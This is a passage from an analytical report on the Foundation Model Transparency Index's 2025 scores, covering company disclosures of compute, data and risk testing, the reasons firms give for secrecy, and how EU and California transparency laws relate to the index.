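| AI21 Labs | Main public data sources | Much the same list, with no breakdown by subject | Stricter question |
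| OpenAI | Who owned the computers used for training | Nothing | Withdrawn |
| OpenAI | How it enforces its usage policy | Less than before | Withdrawn, though some questions also changed |
| Meta | A long technical paper | A short model card | Withdrawn |
| Mistral | The model's weights | No weights | Different flagship |

### AI21 Labs drops its training figures

AI21 Labs, which is near the top of the ranking, made the clearest withdrawal. Wan and colleagues point out that in 2024 it disclosed the computation used to build Jurassic-2 (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations), its electricity use (570 to 760 megawatt-hours) and its carbon emissions, but it disclosed none of these for Jamba 1.6. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the company's answers on computation, training time and cost are all "Not Disclosed".

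AI21 Labs gave the same paragraph for electricity, emissions and water, saying that its cloud providers, Amazon and Google, have sustainability programmes. The scorers gave no points for this, although under the 2025 rules they would have accepted a clear statement that the cloud providers hold the figures and won't share them. AI21 Labs probably couldn't have made that statement very convincingly, since it had estimated its electricity use a year earlier.

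When asked how much data it had used, AI21 Labs gave the number of parameters in its models. It may have misread the question, but it could have corrected its answer when it contested its draft scores, which it did more successfully than any other company.

The missing data size matters more than one point suggests. Outsiders usually estimate the computation behind a language model with a rule of thumb:

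computation ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens

AI21 Labs gives the first number, 94 billion for the larger Jamba model, but not the second, so the computation can't be estimated from them. It can't be estimated from the hardware either. The company says it used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google, but doesn't say for how long.

Other losses have more to do with the new indicators. AI21 Labs again named its main public datasets and earned the point for them. But it wrote that an internal tool had classified its data as 80% English and 20% unknown, which was too vague for the new indicator on languages.

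Computing power and the properties of the training data account for only 14 of the 100 points, so AI21 Labs still scored 66 despite earning two of those 14. It earned 11 of the 12 points for explaining how it acquires data, and every point for its policy on the model's behaviour.

In 2024 the company said that its contracts stopped it from publishing how it protected its data labourers. In 2025 it disclosed that its own staff in Israel produce all its new human-written data, for salaries of $60,000 to $150,000, and that it trains on text from users of Wordtune, its writing assistant, with their permission.

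### OpenAI and Meta say less about their new models

OpenAI stopped naming the company whose computers it trains on. Changes in the scoring probably don't explain this, because the questions on computing power stayed largely the same and nine of the 13 companies answered this question. It is also unclear what OpenAI gains by keeping the name secret.

OpenAI disclosed little else about how it built o3. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company earned one of the 29 points for data and computing power, by naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. Most of its other answers in this area are just "Not disclosed", with no reason given. Several repeat general sentences from the document OpenAI released with the model, such as that its data processing includes "rigorous filtering".

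OpenAI wrote its own report and Anthropic didn't, but Anthropic disclosed more. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic missed, one for a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and one for its policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic earned the other 33 of OpenAI's 35 points, plus 13 that OpenAI missed. A company can agree to take part and still leave most of the form empty, so taking part is weak evidence of transparency.

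OpenAI also said less about how it enforces its usage policy. The index team had replaced some of the questions on that subject, which may explain part of the drop in OpenAI's score. The company does publish some related figures on its *Trust & transparency* page, including a count of 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation that it sent to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026.

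Some withdrawals don't affect the score. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that OpenAI decided not to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". This didn't lower OpenAI's score in the index, because the team scored o3 instead.

Meta's fall was much larger. Stanford HAI links it to the lack of a technical report for Llama 4. Meta published a model card, but Fortune describes it as brief and limited in detail. In 2025, Meta earned one of five points for disclosing the model's risks and none for explaining how it reduces them. It still disclosed some information, including the amount of training data and an estimate of its emissions.

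The missing technical report explains less than it seems to, because Meta could have included the same information in the transparency report it wrote for this edition. It evidently chose not to, or lacked the time.

Wan and colleagues also found that fewer companies now explain the stages of training and the purpose of each, and they mention Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI when discussing this decline. IBM describes four stages in a few short paragraphs. A company would probably lose little of its competitive advantage by disclosing this in general terms.

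### Google's late documents and Mistral's closed model

Google published its documents for Gemini 2.5 late. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that the first was a six-page model card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and described a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. Google denied breaking its commitments and promised a longer technical report once the model was final.

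The longer report did appear, and Google cites it in its answers to the index. British lawmakers still wrote to the company in 2025, asking it to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it and to commit to a timetable for publishing safety evaluations.

An index published every year or so is bad at detecting delays like this. The documents existed by the time the scorers read Google's answers. Google may have lost one point because of the delay, since a company earns that point only if it publishes its risk evaluation when it releases the model, and Google was not among the four companies that earned it. But one point hardly reflects the fact that the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro without the full documentation.

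The best explanation for Mistral's 37-point loss is its change of flagship model, from the open-weight Mistral 7B to the closed Mistral Medium 3. Companies that release a model's weights tend to publish its size and design too, and Mistral earned no points for any of these in 2025. It was also the only company to earn no points for explaining how its model should behave, but that has little to do with whether the weights are public.

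Amazon's score hardly changed, although it had moved from a text model to Nova Premier, which also takes images and video. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed how many outsiders get special access to their models. Amazon earned no points for basic information about its model.

### What IBM disclosed that nobody else did

IBM named its data suppliers, released training code and gave limited access to its data. It was also the only company to break down its training data by subject and to publish risk tests that others can repeat.

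According to IBM's answers, which Stanford CRFM published, finance and business make up 40% of the data IBM collected, news and politics 10%, and computer code 7%. IBM calculated these shares before deciding how heavily to use each source, so the mixture it trained on could be quite different.

Some of IBM's less prominent answers are more useful. For example, IBM gives early access to the operators of two public leaderboards, which rank models by test results or users' votes. It makes the unflattering disclosure that it sees its results privately and can then decide not to publish them. A reader who knows this will be more suspicious when a model is missing from a leaderboard.

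IBM also discloses that, before release, a model must average at least 0.8 across seven kinds of harm on AttaQ, a set of hostile prompts that IBM published. Granite 3.0's scores ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception. Outsiders can run the same prompts, and they can object that an average lets a good result on one kind of harm make up for a bad result on another.

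IBM also reported that it used 37% of its computing power to work out the best mixture of data and only 16% for pre-training. Judging the resources behind a model from its final training run alone would therefore greatly underestimate them.

IBM also says that it made artificial training data with several models, including two from Mistral and one from Microsoft. It then says that Granite is not "dependent on or derived from any other model", and it got the point for that as well. The scorers don't seem to have followed this up. It is arguable whether training on another model's output makes a model dependent on it, but the scoring rules count distillation, in which one model learns from another, as dependence, and IBM's process sounds at least close to distillation.

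### Comparing IBM's figures with Writer's

Writer scored 72 with a different kind of disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company gives many quantities, including 4 trillion tokens of pre-training text, 456 billion parameters and a team of 22 people, but it doesn't name its crawler or any of its public datasets or data suppliers.

Because IBM and Writer both gave figures for computation, electricity, water and cost, an outsider can in principle compare the two.

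| | IBM, Granite 3.0 8B | Writer, Palmyra X5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations, final training run | 5.66 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Arithmetic operations, including experiments | 5.3 × 10²⁴ (all Granite 3.0 models) | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours, final training run | 832,102 | 340,000 |
| Electricity assumed per chip, with overheads | 0.91 kW | 0.4 kW |
| Electricity | 757 MWh | 140 MWh |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 295 tonnes | 55 tonnes |
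| Water assumed per kWh | 2.83 litres | 0.2 litres |
| Water | 2.1 million litres | about 28,000 litres |
| Cost | $10 million | $7–8 million |

IBM's figures are mostly consistent with each other. It calculated training compute by measuring how much work its chips did in an hour and multiplying that by the number of chip-hours. The rule of thumb gives nearly the same total, since 6 × 8 billion parameters × 12 trillion tokens is 5.8 × 10²³. The electricity, emissions and water figures are also based on the chip-hours. IBM therefore earned five points largely by multiplying one number by various constants, though the number is useful and IBM shows its working.

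Writer's figures are harder to believe. It reports twice as much computation as IBM in less than half as many chip-hours, so each chip would have done about five times as much work per hour. IBM used Nvidia H100s. Writer says in one answer that it used 512 H100s and in another that it used a mixture of H100s and older, slower A100s. It got the points for both answers. Writer estimated its computation with the rule of thumb, so one of the inputs is probably wrong.

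Most of the apparent difference in environmental impact between Writer and IBM comes from their assumptions. If Writer had used IBM's electricity figure, it would have reported about 309 megawatt-hours for its training run instead of 140. With IBM's water figure as well, it would have reported around 880,000 litres of water, about 30 times what it did report. IBM took its water figure from its own data centre, while Writer used one from published research and warned that it was a lower bound. Writer's method has also changed. The electricity and chip-hours it reported for its 2024 flagship model work out at almost 0.9 kW per chip, more than double what it assumed a year later.

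The costs aren't comparable either. IBM priced its chip-hours at a market rate of $2.25 each and divided up the cost of work shared by several models. Its $10 million apparently leaves out salaries and payments for licensed data, though the index's example of a good answer includes both. Writer says it spent around $6 million on computing and $1.5 million on research and development. Wan and colleagues infer from this that 80% of the money went on the final training run, but Writer reports that the run accounted for only 4% of the computation used to develop the model.

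The disclosures are still useful despite these problems. Outsiders can find the problems only because the two companies published their numbers and, usually, their methods. Knowing that a model of this size costs about $10 million in computing is also better than knowing nothing. But the scorers award a point if a figure is present and the method is clear, so readers who want to rely on the figure have to check it themselves.

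### Answers that mainly satisfy the rule

IBM's answers stayed close to the samples that came with the 2025 list. Its lists of capabilities and risks begin with the same words as the samples. To explain why it can't disclose what it pays Webhose, a data supplier, IBM used the sample sentence and added the supplier's name.

For most of IBM's answers this does no harm, since the numbers and names are its own. AI21 Labs's answers on artificial data are more worrying. The sample answer describes a developer that generates the data with its previous model and an early version of its current one. AI21 Labs gave the same answer, with Jamba 1.5 and Jamba 1.6 filled in. Its next answer, on what the data is for, follows the sample just as closely. This may all be true, because it is a common way to produce such data, but a reader can't tell whether the company described its own process or only adapted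 the sample.

Some short answers earned a full point but gave the public almost no information. When asked what it does after the main phase of training to reduce a model's risks, IBM wrote: "Safety risks are addressed during the SFT phase of alignment." SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model on examples of good answers. Nearly every developer does this, so the public learns little about IBM from the answer.

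The company Writer got a point for saying it did not know how its suppliers treat their data labourers. In its previous answer, it had described the instructions, onboarding and feedback its annotators received for tasks such as labelling patterns of financial risk and ranking the model's answers. Since Writer knew this much about the work, it could presumably find out what the annotators are paid.

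Writer earned the point on free access for researchers by stating that it has no such programme, and IBM earned it by stating that the general public can't apply. AI21 Labs has a programme and explained where to apply and how it chooses applicants, but it got zero because it hadn't promised a decision within a reasonable time. The rule is defensible as a test of disclosure, since Writer's answer is complete and AI21 Labs' isn't, but a researcher looking for access would be better off with AI21 Labs.

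An outsider can learn a lot from IBM's report. IBM may have earned a few of its points through phrasing, but it would still be far ahead of every other company without them. Writer's score is less solid because it earned more of its points by stating that it lacks information or doesn't do something.

### What IBM says about its motives

IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* attributes the score to a principle that guided the Granite team from the start. It says few of the people who built the models were surprised by the score. It also makes a sales argument by contrasting IBM with competitors whose scores have slipped while businesses put more AI into sensitive systems.

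Both motives are probably real, since IBM's business customers have reason to value openness. AI21 Labs gave a similar commercial reason in 2024. But IBM held the same principle that year and scored 64, so the principle alone doesn't explain a gain of 31 points. None of this shows whether IBM disclosed more because of the ranking.

### The reasons companies give for keeping facts secret

Anthropic says it withholds information mainly because disclosure would harm its competitive position. IBM's openness isn't a very good test of this claim, because Granite 3.0 8B is a small model and a rival would learn little about building Claude from Granite's electricity use.

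DeepSeek is a better comparison because it competes more directly with Anthropic. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek disclosed how long R1's final training run took, what hardware it used, who provided the hardware and how the company divided computing power among its teams. Anthropic disclosed none of these for Claude 4. Anthropic might reply that DeepSeek has less to protect because it releases its weights. That could explain why Anthropic withheld the details of training, but not why it didn't name its computing provider.

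Google relies more on security arguments. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google argues that detailed reporting of training data "provides a roadmap for attackers". It mentions data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material where a developer will collect it, and attacks that extract private information from a finished model.

These risks exist. Someone who knew exactly which websites Google collects could tamper with them before the next round of collection, and someone who knew which datasets had gone into Gemini would have a better idea of what to try to extract from it. IBM and AI21 Labs named their main public datasets anyway, which shows that a company can take this risk. But they may be less attractive targets than Google, so the risk may be greater for Google.

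But Google applies the argument broadly. It cites safety and security when asked which organisations supply its human-written data, though it's not obvious how an attacker would use a contractor's name. It just says "We do not disclose this" when asked about the amount of data and the mix of languages. Writer disclosed both, and its language shares (82% English, 5.3% Spanish and so on) would hardly help anyone trying to poison a dataset.

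Google also avoids questions that have nothing to do with security. When asked what it pays its data labourers, it didn't say, and instead referred to guidelines it had helped develop, which recommend paying above the local living wage.

Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, explained how they protect their models' weights from theft, so security concerns don't rule out all disclosure about security. If a company can describe its defences in general terms without weakening them, it can probably describe its training data in general terms too.

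AI21 Labs cited contracts as its reason for not naming its data suppliers. IBM named all four of its suppliers, including the one whose payment terms it had to keep secret. IBM's answer shows that some suppliers don't mind being named, though AI21 Labs' contracts may well be stricter. A developer can ask for permission to name a supplier before signing a contract.

A company could reasonably object that some of these things have no standard measure. The gap between IBM's and Writer's water figures supports this, and a company that used a realistic assumption would look worse than one that used a generous one. The objection is much weaker for computation. Google says it endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method but still didn't earn the point for reporting how much computation it had used. Where methods differ, a developer could publish its chip-hours and let others choose the assumptions.

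### Lawsuits and competition

Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons why companies are secretive about how they build models. First, copyright litigation gives developers good reason not to say what is in their training data. The researchers cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had sued it. Second, companies now invest so much in computing power that they may treat any information about it as a competitive advantage.

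Companies themselves have cited competition, as OpenAI did in 2024 and Anthropic did in 2025, but the fear of lawsuits is an inference. Google says it withholds its data sources for security reasons, and OpenAI now gives no reason. A company worried about copyright claims would hardly say so in a public questionnaire, so its silence doesn't count against the lawsuit explanation, but nobody can confirm that explanation from the answers.

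IBM's data processing is some indirect evidence that legal risk discourages developers from disclosing their data sources. The company says it blocks websites known to share pirated material and removes code whose licence doesn't permit free reuse. A developer that does this has less to fear from publishing a list of sources than one that trained on pirated books, whose list would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

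Copyright can't explain everything that companies withhold about data, though. No author could sue over the share of French in a dataset or the wages of the people who labelled it. Copyright has even less to do with electricity use or the name of a cloud provider. Competition explains more of these omissions, but not all of them. Some may come from a general habit of secrecy, where a company publishes a fact only when it has a reason to.

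## 2026: disclosure required by law, and what companies publish now

The December 2025 scores are still the latest. Stanford HAI described the index as annual when it announced them, but in late July 2026 Stanford CRFM still listed the December 2025 edition as the newest. A 2026 journal paper by Wan and colleagues covers that same edition. Companies have since replaced the models it scored, such as Claude 4 and o3, so the ranking no longer describes their best products.

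Disclosure law has changed more than the index has. Two California disclosure laws took effect in January 2026, and in August the European Union gained the power to fine developers that break its rules. Together, these laws require companies to publish outlines of their training data and summaries of their risk tests. They don't require companies to tell the public how much computing power a model took, one of the areas where scores had fallen furthest.

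### How the index reached lawmakers

The best-documented case of lawmakers using the index is the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced in the US House in December 2023, two months after the first edition. The bill never passed. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission set rules on what developers of widely used models must publish, including where their training data came from.

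Beyer is still writing AI bills, but their aim has shifted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals, including a draft by Beyer and two colleagues. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. A government that tests models itself depends less on what developers choose to publish, though the public may not see the test results.

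The index team also claims some influence on the EU's AI Act. That is harder to believe, because the European Parliament had already voted in June 2023 for a duty to summarise copyrighted training data, four months before the first scores were published. The index may have strengthened the case for rules already proposed, but it can't have been the source of that duty.

The index has also influenced policy through people who worked on it. Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the transparency part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. He and Scott Singer were also lead authors of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), that report first set out the approach behind California's main AI law, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

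So ideas from the index may well have entered these rules even if no official ever looked up a company's score. A future edition of the index would also partly measure companies' compliance with rules that one of its leads helped write.

### Two laws on training data

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, developers must post the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model by the day it goes on sale in the EU.

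The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*. That grace period covers GPT-4 and Claude 4, but not the flagship models of 2026.

A complete summary names the developer's crawlers, its main public datasets and the websites it scraped most heavily. It also states whether the developer used its customers' data and what synthetic data it made. Several of these items match indicators in the 2025 index, partly because the index team had aligned its data questions with the template. OpenAI already had the point for crawlers, and could probably earn more points by copying its EU summary into its next transparency report.

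But the template requires less detail than the index. Developers report the amount of text by ticking a range, and the middle range runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens, while the index requires a figure. The template has no field for each language's share of the data or for data labellers' pay. It also requires much less information about licensed data than about scraped data, so a company can buy a large collection of books or news articles without naming the seller.

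California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. A developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets, including their sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether it bought or licensed any of them. Copyright and personal information were among the topics on which only one developer scored in the index's 2024 edition. Here too, developers can give the size of the data as a general range. The law has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would have to rely on other legislation.

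### Reports on risk, and who reads them

California's other law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, also took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

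By meeting these duties, a company could earn points for evaluating risks before release and describing its safeguards. In 2025 only four of the 13 companies had tested for the risks they listed and published the results on time. The framework must also cover how the company secures its models' weights, though eight companies had already earned the point for that.

However, the only risks the law addresses are disasters that could kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage, so a company can comply without testing whether its model is biased or gives bad medical advice.

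SB 53 also appears not to cover IBM and Writer, the index's two highest scorers. The final training runs they reported used about 1/180 and 1/80 of the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law does apply to the companies that disclosed the least about computing power, but it doesn't require them to disclose more about it. Readers can infer only that those companies' models passed the threshold.

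The EU's Code of Practice covers far more information, but the public never sees most of it. Signatories fill in a form with the model's size, design, training time, computation and energy use. They give some of this to companies that build on the model and keep the rest ready for regulators. The Code only encourages them to consider publishing any of this information. For the most advanced models, they also send the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report, and publish a summary if necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building one of these models. The Commission's AI Office has been receiving information from developers and holding technical talks with them since August 2025.

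| Rule | What the public gets | Indicators it could raise | What stays out of public view |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | Types and main sources of data, crawlers, most-scraped sites | Crawling, public datasets, customers' data, artificial data | Exact size, language shares, data sellers, labour |
| EU Code of Practice | Sometimes a summary of safety reports | Risk evaluation and safeguards | Computation, energy use and model size, which go to regulators |
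| California SB 53 | A safety framework and a report with each frontier model | Risk evaluation, outside testing, security of weights, whistleblowing | Incident reports, which go to the state; all training inputs |
| California AB 2013 | A summary of datasets | Data sources, licensing, personal information | Exact size, prices, labour |

None of the four rules in the table would make a company publish enough to earn any of the index's nine points for computing power and its environmental effects. The rules also don't require companies to publish usage statistics or information about their largest government contracts, so a company could follow all four and still score badly.

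Legal criteria can also make a company look better than the index does. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of models for the German public sector, checked the documentation of 39 models against 21 questions based on the AI Act. The models averaged 64% of the available points. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models got 74%, as did two small Llama models from Meta. On the index, OpenAI scored 35 and Meta 31, though for different models and on harder questions. Both companies can evidently document a model well when they release its weights.

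### Enforcement has barely begun

The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that the AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission had proposed delaying other parts of the Act in November 2025, but according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the proposal does not directly affect the AI Office's enforcement powers.

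Three weeks later the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies with the most advanced models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expects companies to have their documents in order.

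Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office was expected to take up safety and security first, so it seems likely to leave thin data summaries for later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed afterwards. The answers go to the Commission, and the public will see them only if the companies or the Commission publish them.

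The EU will not check the contents of training-data summaries line by line, though it can act on complaints or on warnings from its panel of scientists. The summaries therefore have the same weakness as the index, whose scorers also took companies at their word. In an open letter, three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote that the most demanding duties in the safety rules also depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. One of the groups, Pour Demain, had found the AI Office's planned staff and budget too small for the job, according to Lawfare.

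California's SB 53 goes further, at least as written. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe it as relying on companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify it. They add that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports, which gives them inside knowledge but also a stake in the law's outcome.

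### Did the Code raise the scores of companies that signed it?

Companies that signed the Code scored higher in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer signed all of it and averaged 49. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney did not sign and averaged 34. (xAI, which scored 14, signed only the chapter on safety.)

The timing makes it unlikely that the Code caused this. Companies wrote their first answers in the spring of 2025, before the Commission published the final Code on 10 July. They had seen drafts, and some revised their answers later, but nobody was yet following the finished version. Most of the information the Code requires also goes to regulators, and companies get no credit in the index for that.

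The same seven signatories averaged 52 in 2024, so their average fell by two or three points while the Code was being developed. The gap between the groups depends on IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses that want documentation. Without those two, the signatories averaged 36, two points above the companies that didn't sign.

A company that already keeps good records can sign the Code with little extra work, while one that would rather not disclose has a reason to refuse. Meta, whose score had just fallen by 29 points, refused to sign. Its refusal and its silence about Llama 4 may well have had the same cause. Measuring the Code's effect would require scoring the same companies again now that the EU can enforce the rules, preferably with the same questions.

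### What developers publish about their 2026 models

Computing power is the clearest gap. In December 2026, three researchers at Our World in Data, a site that publishes statistics on global problems, called on AI companies to report the computation behind each model. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) shows a timeline of the leading models, none of which has a computation figure from its developer. For almost every model of the past year, outsiders don't have even a rough estimate. Epoch AI's estimates, where they exist, can be wrong by a factor of 30.

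Earlier in the index's history, the same gap mattered mostly for energy use and cost. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue that without the figures, nobody outside the companies and a few regulators can tell whether AI's progress comes more from added computing power or from better methods. This matters because chip factories and power stations take years to build, so progress that depends on them may slow down, while progress from better methods faces no such limit and could leave governments little time to react.

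Ritchie writes that the companies already have the number because regulators require it, which weakens the excuse that reporting is a burden. Competition is a better excuse, and Anthropic used it in 2025. Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's article, also objected that companies would count operations in different ways and that an operation on an old chip isn't equivalent to one on a new chip. The mismatch between IBM's and Writer's figures in the 2025 index supports his objection. But an inconsistent figure from the developer would still be much better than an estimate that may be thirty times too high or too low.

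Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports how the company allocates its computing power, how much of its research AI performs and how well staff oversee its AI agents. Reporting the allocation is a change, since Anthropic scored nothing in 2025 for disclosing how it divides computing power. The allocation shows only shares, though, so it doesn't reveal the total computing power used for any one model. The company also plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations verify the measurements. The index has never had this kind of verification.

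OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all released their 2026 flagships after the EU and California duties to disclose training data began. In 2025, OpenAI's usual answer to the index on training data was "not disclosed". Developers can no longer lawfully withhold all of this information for a model on sale in either place. The law requires only an outline, so Google can still withhold the exact quantity of data and the mix of languages, as it did for Gemini 2.5.

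Even developers that release their models' weights have not become more forthcoming about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its data. Islam and Zaman's *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 open models or groups of models, released up to August 2026, on 24 of the index's indicators. The average score was 8.9 out of 24, and only two met the standard for reporting the computation used in the final training run.

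Islam and Zaman also scored every release on the same questions, whereas the index's questions changed between 2024 and 2025. They compared each release with the previous one in the same family. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's score was 6 for three releases, then fell to 5, 4 and 3. Microsoft's Phi models rose from 5 to 9 before dropping to 3. Meta's first Llama paper named its data sources and the share it drew from each, but no later Llama report did.

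ChatGPT did the first round of scoring, and the second author checked the first author's records instead of scoring from scratch, so individual points may be wrong. The sample is also selective and leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude. Still, these results are better evidence of declining disclosure than the fall in the index's average, because changes in the questions or companies can't explain them.

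Companies publish far more about risk. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns model cards into trading cards, lets readers compare the safety evidence for recent models from all four companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Meta's inclusion is notable because it earned one point out of five for disclosing Llama 4's risks.

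More pages of test results don't necessarily tell the public how safe a model is. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. They report scores on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on those tests. The index would give points for publishing such results and has no way to deduct points if they mean little.

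### Promises and audiences

Executives have been promising more openness. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company wanted to "overcommunicate and be extremely transparent". The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Anthropic's new measurements are at least a start on that. By December, neither company had published how much computation went into its leading models, although they would need no new system to collect this information. The evidence so far suggests that the companies are becoming more open about the problems they find and fix, but not about the resources they use.

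Some specialists doubt that publishing more is the right aim. In 2026, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance for responsible AI, released draft recommendations on what companies should put in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Allison-Hope, a consultant to the nonprofit, and Wallace, who works there, explain the reasoning in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026). They want a company to decide first who will read a report, then include whatever could change that reader's decisions. Investors need to know about threats to the business and who on the board is responsible for them. A model's test scores may help a researcher but are unlikely to mean much to an investor.

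They cite Anthropic's reports on misuse as a good example, because each describes real cases for the governments and security teams that have to deal with them. The September 2026 report covers a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. A reader learns more from that account than from many answers that earned a point in the 2025 index.

This is a fair criticism of a list that gives the same weight to a model's energy use and its terms of service. But an audience-based report leaves the company to judge what its readers need, and companies have judged for years that the public doesn't need to know about training data. A company could also leave computation out of its reports to investors and customers because it might not change their decisions, although people trying to forecast AI progress need it badly. The index's fixed list makes that omission visible. Allison-Hope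 and Wallace also want comparable figures on a regular schedule. Companies don't provide these, and the index hasn't kept a regular schedule either, with gaps of seven and nearly nineteen months between editions.

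## Does being ranked make companies disclose more?

The index has clearly led companies that agreed to answer its questions to disclose information. There is much less evidence that companies disclose more because they dislike a low rank. When they released a new model, they often didn't disclose the same kinds of information about it as they had about the old one.

The effects of the questionnaire and the ranking need separate evidence. Companies could disclose facts in response to a questionnaire even if nobody published a ranking, and a company embarrassed by its ranking for a month could still publish no more a year later. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the index "likely contributes" to greater transparency. They also warned that it is notoriously hard to work out why a company changes its behaviour, because companies rarely explain themselves and usually have several reasons.

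### What the questions bring out

The best evidence that the questionnaire led companies to disclose more is the new information they provided in 2024, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Some of this information was not entirely new, because Bommasani and colleagues also counted answers that clarified existing documents. Amazon, for instance, explained how its usage policy and its policy on the model's behaviour fit together. It said it looks for abuse automatically, may ask a customer about it, and may suspend a customer who won't comply. Its user guide had already covered part of this.

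The 2025 figures mix new facts with corrections and clarifications even more. Wan and colleagues report that companies gained an average of 9.71 points by replying to their draft scores, but don't say how many companies the average covers. Companies gain whole points, so 13 companies could have averaged 9.69 or 9.77 but not 9.71. Seven companies sharing 68 points would average 9.71, and seven companies wrote their own reports. If the average covers only those seven, their replies raised the overall 2025 average by about five points rather than almost ten. Anthropic and DeepSeek also replied, so the true effect may be a little larger.

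In 2023, companies could contest their scores only on the basis of documents that were already public, and the eight that did gained an average of 1.25 points. This gives a rough estimate of the effect of clarification alone. If clarification had added the same amount in 2025, fresh disclosure would account for more than eight of the 9.71 points gained. That is probably too high. Many of the 2025 indicators require several details for a single point, so a company could gain the point by restating a known fact more fully. It could also gain a point by explaining that a supplier held the missing figure. The team changed a few scores itself to apply the same standard to everyone. Fresh disclosure could plausibly account for as few as three points of the gain or as many as eight.

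The 9.71 points also leave out any new facts that companies had included in their first drafts, so they don't measure everything companies disclosed in response to the questions.

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included protecting their models' weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did this, according to work by Wang and colleagues that Wan and colleagues cite. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies earned the point for disclosing how they protect weights, and Wan and colleagues say this is because the index led some of them to make new disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so this isn't a clean before-and-after test, but it suggests that companies disclose more in response to a specific question than after making a general promise.

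Sending a company questions doesn't get it to disclose more if it has decided to keep quiet. OpenAI, for example, made only one new disclosure in 2024. The team has also published a ranking every time it has sent out its questionnaire, so nobody knows how many companies would have answered without being scored.

For two months after the first edition, ten companies had a public rank but no questionnaire to fill in. By the end of that time, AI21 Labs' score from already public information had risen by only three points, and OpenAI's had not risen. Neither company seems to have rushed to publish more because of its rank, though two months isn't long for a large company to approve new documents.

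### A test borrowed from face recognition

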